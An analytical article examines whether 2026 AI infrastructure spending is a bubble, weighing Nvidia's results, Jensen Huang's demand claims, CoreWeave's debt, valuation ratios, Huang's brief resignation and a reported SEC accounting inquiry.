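In one respect, double ordering is harder in AI than in graphics cards, because Nvidia has a few very large customers and can ask them where they plan to install the chips. But an AI start-up can ask three cloud companies for the same computing power, and each may order GPUs to meet the request. Nvidia would then see three orders that looked genuine. No public figures show how common this was, but the start-ups that were looking for tenants by December had at least committed to more servers than they could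 use.

The shortage of chips can also ease before the shortage of places to run them. In an October episode of the investment podcast BG2, the co-host Clark Tang said that customers had announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of chips, while land, power and buildings would be ready for only 35–40, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. If suppliers delivered all those chips, 20–30% of them would have nowhere to run. Customers can still order more chips than they have buildings for. Huang replied that scarce power would help Nvidia, because customers would choose the chips that produced the most tokens per watt. That may raise Nvidia's share of the market, but it does not create room for more chips.

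Shortages don't last when suppliers are working to end them, as Huang was urging them to do. In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang about a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia would have $250 billion of purchase commitments, compared with the $95.2 billion it had reported in February. Huang said that many of his suppliers' investments were an implicit commitment too, because they had made them after he told their chief executives how big the industry was going to be. A new chip factory takes two or three years to build, so much of the capacity that suppliers ordered in 2026 will arrive at about the same time, around 2028 or 2029, whether or not Huang's forecast has come true.

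So the shortages made a glut less likely in 2026 and 2027. They gave no assurance that a later one would be small.

### "Not today"

In mid-October, technology shares fell worldwide, and the 20 largest technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a week, according to Wallstreetcn. On 14 October, Huang told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in London that a bubble occurs when supply exceeds demand. The Chinese news site IT Home reports that he thought this might happen eventually but had not happened yet, because demand was far greater than supply.

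This definition made his claim hard to refute, since nobody disputed that chips were scarce. It covers overbuilt capacity but not overpriced shares. It also identifies a bubble only when the bubble is about to burst. Cisco was short of components for much of 2000, when its shares had already begun to collapse, so by Huang's test there was no bubble in Cisco at its peak.

Investors worried more about financing than about chips, and mainly about CoreWeave, which had borrowed about $30 billion to build data centres. Nvidia sold chips to CoreWeave and owned about 10% of its shares. On 15 October, Huang told Bloomberg in Stockholm that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling and that Nvidia did not need to "backstop" it, meaning to promise support if it ran out of money. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record on the same day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs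 no backstop*).

That insurance, a credit default swap, cost almost $12 a year for every $100 of debt, up from $4.50 in June. If lenders expect to lose $60 of each $100 in a default, a $12 premium is fair when the chance of default is about 20% a year, or roughly two in three over five years. Insurers also charge for taking the risk, so the real chance was probably lower. But investors clearly did not agree that CoreWeave's finances were getting stronger.

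CoreWeave's shares closed almost 6% higher after Huang's remarks, having lost more than 18% in the previous two days. But by 23 October, Parekh was reporting that CoreWeave and two similar companies had fallen 15–20% in a week and that CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in Berlin on 22 October, Huang said that demand for the newer cloud companies was extremely strong but that a shortage of capital was holding back their growth, the Chinese financial news agency Cailian reported. He expected the problem to solve itself in time, according to IT Home. Acknowledging the shortage was a more important concession than his remarks about a future surplus. In the summer, Wallstreetcn's summary of his views had explicitly ruled out a lack of capital as the bottleneck.

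A shortage of capital, unlike a shortage of land or power, can occur because lenders doubt that they will be repaid. In September, Huang had told Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion and can bring in $40–50 billion a year in rent. If that were typical, lenders would be competing to finance CoreWeave. A gigawatt can power perhaps 500,000 Blackwell GPUs. Rented out constantly at $6.38 an hour each, roughly the spot price of a B200 in late August, they would bring in $28 billion a year, and most customers pay less than the spot price.

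In August, SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) described how a bubble might pop. Supply would have to grow faster than demand from paying customers, and investors would have to stop financing the difference. By October there were signs that investors were withholding financing from the newer cloud companies, but no signs yet that supply was outgrowing demand.

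Nvidia was filling part of the gap itself. In August it had announced partnerships with Goldman Sachs, BlackRock and four other investment companies to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Parekh, citing The Information, puts Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres at up to $164.5 billion as of July, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. That figure is the maximum Nvidia could have to pay rather than the amount it expects to pay, and it equals more than half of the company's revenue over the previous four quarters. Defaults would be most likely when demand for Nvidia's chips was weak. The guarantees made Nvidia's denial of a bubble more sincere, but they also increased the losses its shareholders could face if the denial was wrong.

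### A division of demand

Huang gave his most detailed answer on the BG2 podcast, in an episode released on 15 October. The host, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, estimated that the leading AI labs and some companies that run models would together take in about $200 billion in 2026. To justify trillions of dollars of capital spending, he said, that revenue would have to double to $400 billion in 2027 and again to $800 billion in 2028. He asked Huang how confident he was that this would happen.

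Huang replied that people were asking about the wrong customers. According to Huxiu and Wallstreetcn, he divided demand for Nvidia's computing into three parts.

| Source of demand | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classical computing | About a third | Data processing, scientific simulation, fraud detection, recommendation systems |
| Frontier AI labs | 25–30% | Five or six labs, including those of Meta, xAI, Google and Anthropic |
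| Start-ups and newer cloud companies | About a third | Thousands of companies, about 80% of them using open models |

He said the classical part would exist without any AI labs and was growing by 30–40% a year. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be hugely successful, but said their revenue did not have to approach $1 trillion for the spending to make sense.

If the split is accurate, Nvidia is less exposed to the AI labs than many fear. If the labs halved their use of its chips, Nvidia would lose around 14% of its sales, which would be painful but not catastrophic. Huxiu advises investors to wait until the split appears in Nvidia's formal accounts, because it came from a seller describing its own customers. The categories are also loosely defined. CoreWeave, for example, is a newer cloud company that rents much of its capacity to large AI developers, and Huang did not explain where he counted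 it.

The classical part accounts for a smaller share of Nvidia's growth than of its sales. In the quarter to July, it made up a third of revenue, or about $32 billion. If it had grown by 35% in a year, it was about $24 billion a year earlier, or half of Nvidia's revenue at the time. Revenue from AI labs, start-ups and newer cloud companies would then have grown from $23 billion to $64 billion, which is more than four-fifths of the year's growth by Huang's figures.

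Those customers also depend most on investors. Huang told Klein that venture capitalists had put $500 billion into AI companies in six months. Many of the start-ups in his last category must have paid their rent from that money. There are more of them than there are labs, but they would not necessarily be more reliable if investors lost confidence, because they would all find it harder to raise money at the same time.

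His claim about revenue is hard to reconcile with his forecast. On the same podcast, he repeated that the world would spend $3–4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade, and said he would not be surprised if spending eventually reached $10 trillion a year. If the frontier labs still accounted for 25–30% of the $3–4 trillion, their share would be between $750 billion and $1.2 trillion a year. Once spending levelled off, that equipment would need to bring in about as much every year, after running costs. Five or six labs would split that amount, and Meta and Google could cover part of theirs from advertising, so OpenAI and Anthropic might not need $1 trillion between them, but the labs as a group would need close to that.

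### Thirteen times profit

Nvidia's results supported Huang's claim better than his arithmetic did. Its revenue was about $81.5 billion in the quarter it reported in May, up 85% from a year earlier, and $96.2 billion in the quarter it reported in August, up 106%. Growth had been 73% in the February results, and it kept rising even though growth rates usually fall as a company gets larger.

Huxiu reports that analysts had raised their forecasts of Nvidia's revenue by 100–200% in a year while the shares had gained only about 20%, which brought the price-to-earnings ratio down to 13 or 14. If the price rises by 20% and expected profit triples, the ratio falls by 60%. Nvidia's forward ratio was 34.6 in late October 2025, and a 60% fall would take it to 13.8.

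The reported ratio of 13 or 14 must be a forward one, which compares Nvidia's market value with the profit it is expected to make. Nvidia's revenue over its last four reported quarters was about $303 billion. If it kept 63% of that as profit, as it had in the February results, it earned about $190 billion. At 13.5 times that profit, the company would have been worth $2.6 trillion, but investors valued it at more than $4 trillion.

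For Huang's side, the low ratio was strong evidence that the shares were not in a bubble. Nvidia's profits had grown faster than its share price, whereas in the late 1990s prices rose much faster than profits. If Nvidia paid out all its profit and investors required an 8% return, a ratio of 13.5 would be fair even if profit grew by only 0.6% a year after the forecast year. A ratio of 34.6 would have required profit to grow by 5.1% a year forever. Nvidia was also acting on this view. Huang said on BG2 that it had spent about 60% of the previous quarter's free cash flow on buying back its own shares.

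Sceptics took the same ratio to mean that investors did not believe the profits would last. If profit fell by a third after the forecast year and stayed at that level, the shares would be worth 36% less than 13.5 times that year's profit. The low ratio therefore made it hard to argue that investors were too optimistic about Nvidia's distant future, but the shares could still be expensive if the hyperscalers and their lenders were too optimistic in their current spending and lending.

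## November and December 2026: record sales and Huang's resignation

Huang resigned four weeks after the BG2 episode, and Nvidia's board took him back 11 days later. In between, the company announced record sales, news organisations reported that the American securities regulator was examining its accounts, and its shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a week.

### Eleven days without Huang

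Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. It gave no reason in the announcement. Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the first chair of Nvidia's board.

*Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), an Associated Press report in Newsday, traces the crisis to Huang's admission of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying. China denies the allegation. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over suspected shipments of restricted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Wired report that Huang's "lack of candor" frustrated the directors.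 Wired's sources considered this the main cause of his departure.

Huang formally resigned, though some accounts say that Nvidia fired him. Jones said that the directors had accepted his resignation unanimously, according to *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (The New Indian Express, 2026). But *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) links to a report from the day before that the board was preparing to oust him, so he may have had little choice.

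Huang wrote online that he would be "honored" to return if the company asked, but Jones told analysts on 17 November that the board did not intend to ask. Six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him. Nvidia said the directors were now satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, were confident that he posed no national security risk. President Trump had publicly called for his return. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump also telephoned Huang twice during his absence.

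Kress went back to being only finance chief. A committee of independent directors is still investigating. *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference* (Betz, 2026) reports that Huang appeared unannounced at the company's conference in Washington on 2 December. The next day he testified to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive.

None of this shows whether companies want AI chips or can earn money with them. It could affect Huang's credibility, since in February he was largely asking people to trust his view of the market. But the directors reportedly objected to his conduct, and nobody has reported that they doubted his account of demand.

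His absence might also have affected supply. Tangermann quotes Elon Musk as writing that many of Huang's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". In April, Huang had similarly described his suppliers' investments as an implicit commitment. Suppliers who had relied on his word could have slowed their expansion when he left, leaving Nvidia with fewer chips to sell despite unchanged demand. Kress evidently did not expect this, because she raised Nvidia's sales forecast five days after he resigned.

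### $115.8 billion and an extra week

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Analysts had expected total revenue of $109.1 billion, according to Wheatley. Net income was $65.3 billion. The share of revenue left after production costs slipped only from 75.0% to 74.8%, so there was little sign that competition was forcing Nvidia to cut its prices.

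Huang had run the company for that whole quarter. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the next quarter as the first without him, but he ended up missing only 11 days of it.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the next quarter. Analysts had expected about $125 billion. As in February, the company assumed no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s $130 Billion Forecast Lifts U.S. Futures and Asian Stocks* (2026). The forecast is 12% higher than the previous quarter's revenue, but it covers 14 weeks instead of the usual 13.

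| Quarter ending | Revenue | Revenue per week | Growth in weekly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $7.4 billion | 18% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $8.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | $9.3 billion | 4% |

Nvidia usually sells more than it forecasts. It predicted $108 billion for the October quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026), and beat that by 7%. If it beats its new forecast by the same percentage, it will take in about $139 billion, and weekly revenue will have grown by 12%. That would still be a slowdown, though deliveries vary from week to week and one quarter is weak evidence.

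Kress also raised Nvidia's revenue growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Investors had wondered whether the company would drop the forecast. If revenue reaches $130 billion in the January quarter, it will total about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, and 75% growth would bring it to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028.

That is somewhat more than Nvidia needed to meet Huang's March forecast of $1 trillion from Blackwell and Rubin. If data centres keep their present share of Nvidia's revenue, and networking keeps its fiscal 2026 share of data-centre sales, Nvidia would sell about $1.07 trillion of data-centre chips other than networking in the three fiscal years to January 2028, including a little from the older Hopper generation. On these assumptions, it could reach Huang's figure with growth of roughly 55% in fiscal 2028, well below the 75% that Kress predicted.

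Nvidia's customers would have to spend much more too. About $35 billion of the $50–60 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre goes to Nvidia. At that ratio, data-centre sales of almost $690 billion would require customers to spend nearly $1.1 trillion on data centres in a year, compared with about $700 billion in 2026. The November results are strong evidence that demand was real and growing, but they don't show how customers will find that much money.

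### The reported accounting inquiry

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was conducting a civil investigation of Nvidia, including whether the company's disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the SEC's enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues. The New York Times confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage and might not lead to charges.

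*SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) summarises these reports and notes that the SEC declined to comment. Reports from three major news organisations are good grounds for believing that an inquiry exists, but all three relied on unnamed sources, and neither Reuters nor the Times could establish which accounting issues were under review. Nvidia said on 23 November that it would keep cooperating with government investigations, but did not name the SEC. Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia's accounts are wrong.

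Reuters and the New York Times both pointed out that in 2025 Nvidia began dividing its sales by the country of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing address. Singapore then disappeared from the breakdown. According to the Financial Times, as cited by Dina, revenue billed through Singapore had risen 70% to $104 billion by the time Nvidia stopped disclosing it. Many international companies handle their invoices in Singapore, so a billing address there does not show where the chips end up.

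If the inquiry is only about the geography of Nvidia's sales, it has little bearing on whether there was a bubble, because moving $10 billion of sales from Singapore to the United States leaves total revenue the same. The geographic breakdown could still matter to investors judging how much Nvidia might lose from stricter export controls.

An error in the timing of sales would be more serious. If $6 billion of the October quarter's revenue belonged to the next quarter, growth since July would have been 14% instead of 20%, and investors would have overestimated how fast demand was rising. Nvidia would have trouble hiding a large error of this kind for long, because each quarter would start with fewer sales left to record.

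Doubts about whether customers could pay would bear most directly on Huang's claim. A company should record a sale only if it expects the customer to pay. Nvidia has invested in some of its customers and guaranteed obligations of others. If the SEC found that some buyers could not have paid without such help, part of the demand that Huang cited would have depended on Nvidia's own money. There are no reports that the SEC is examining this question.

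Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends in the October quarter, almost seven times as much as in the quarter to January. This is some reassurance, because sales that existed only on paper would not have produced that cash.

The Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December raised a different doubt about demand. Senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, but said he believed smugglers were taking computers with its chips into China. Nvidia's forecasts exclude direct sales to China but would include any chips smugglers bought through other countries. Stricter enforcement would remove those buyers. Other customers would probably replace them while chips are scarce, but Nvidia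 would lose the sales in a surplus. There is no reliable figure for the number of chips sold to smugglers.

### A 14% fall and a 29% rise

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in late trading on 17 November after the results, following a week of losses. They fell steeply on Friday 20 November, the day Reuters reported the accounting inquiry. Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) puts that fall at 13%, presumably a figure from before the close. Dina gives the fall at the close as 14%. By then the shares had fallen for seven weeks in a row, their longest losing run since 2008, and the company had lost $2.6 trillion of market value.

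The inquiry was probably not the only cause. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell more than 4.5% on the same Friday, and Tangermann links the sell-off to long-standing worries about whether the money and debt behind AI would pay off. Anthropic had held its initial public offering two days earlier. Greenwood, Shleifer and You found that heavy share issuance helped distinguish booms that crashed from those that did not, though a single offering is weak evidence.

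Nvidia's shares were down about 40% in a month, according to Tangermann. The same three economists counted a fall of 40% as a crash, but they measured whole industries over two years. Combs (2026), in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*, reports that the shares opened roughly 30% higher on Monday 23 November, when the board reinstated Huang. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Brings Jensen Huang Back As CEO In Dramatic Reversal*, puts the rise at 29%. The shares were still roughly a quarter below their level of a month before.

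Huang's return alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. The drop that The Straits Times linked to his resignation was only 4.3%, though the shares had already been falling as the scandal grew. Investors may have been more relieved by Trump's statement that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Some may have thought Friday's fall was excessive.

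If the $2.6 trillion loss was at least 40% of Nvidia's earlier value, as the two sources' figures indicate, the company was worth no more than about $3.9 trillion on Friday evening.

| Yearly profit used | Profit | Ratio at $3.9 trillion | Ratio after a 29% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter times four | $261 billion | 15 | 19 |
| Fiscal 2028, on Kress's sales forecast | $418 billion | 9 | 12 |

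The last row is based on Nvidia keeping 56% of its revenue as profit, as it did in the October quarter. In February, the shares had sold for 28 times the latest quarter's annualized profit. By November, they sold for about as low a multiple of expected profit as American housebuilders' shares had in 2005. Either the shares were a bargain or buyers were right to expect profits to collapse.

Nvidia looks much more expensive on the cyclically adjusted ratio, one of the measures behind the Bank of England's warning in October 2025. Its average profit over its last ten full fiscal years was about $25 billion, before adjusting for inflation. After Monday's rise, the shares cost about 200 times that average but only 12 times the profit that Kress's forecast implies. The higher ratio is too pessimistic unless Nvidia's profits fall back from their recent level, in which case the lower one is too optimistic.

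Monday's rise added as much as $1.1 trillion to Nvidia's value, although no hyperscaler had announced over the weekend that it would buy more chips. Much of Friday's fall and Monday's rise must have come from legal and political news and changes in investors' mood. Neither Friday's fall nor Monday's opening proved whether an AI bubble had burst.

### Debt and rising AI revenue

Nvidia can meet its sales forecast only if its customers can pay, and some of them will have to borrow. Moody's figures imply that five hyperscalers had about $590 billion of debt at the end of 2025. If they borrowed another $300 billion in a single year, their debt would grow by about half, but they could afford the interest. At 5%, interest on the new debt would be $15 billion a year, less than 3% of the four largest companies' combined operating cash flow in 2025.

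A default by Microsoft or Alphabet is therefore less of a worry than trouble spreading from weaker borrowers. An AI start-up that runs out of investors' money might stop paying a newer cloud company for its servers. The cloud company might then miss payments to its own lenders and landlords, and a landlord might call on a guarantee from Nvidia. Funds that lost money on the cloud company's bonds might sell hyperscalers' bonds to raise cash, which would raise borrowing costs for companies that had never dealt with the start-up. A lender may also not know that several of its loans depend on the same few AI companies.

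AI revenue was rising fast, as Anthropic's growth had shown, but borrowers could get into trouble even if it kept rising. Gerstner expected AI companies to take in roughly $200 billion in 2026, and thought that figure had to double in 2027 to justify the spending. If it grew by half, to $300 billion, the industry would still be $100 billion short of what he thought it needed. The hyperscalers could cover their part of the shortfall with income from advertising, software and older cloud services. CoreWeave and similar companies have no such income, and in October investors were already demanding more than 15% a year to hold CoreWeave's bonds.
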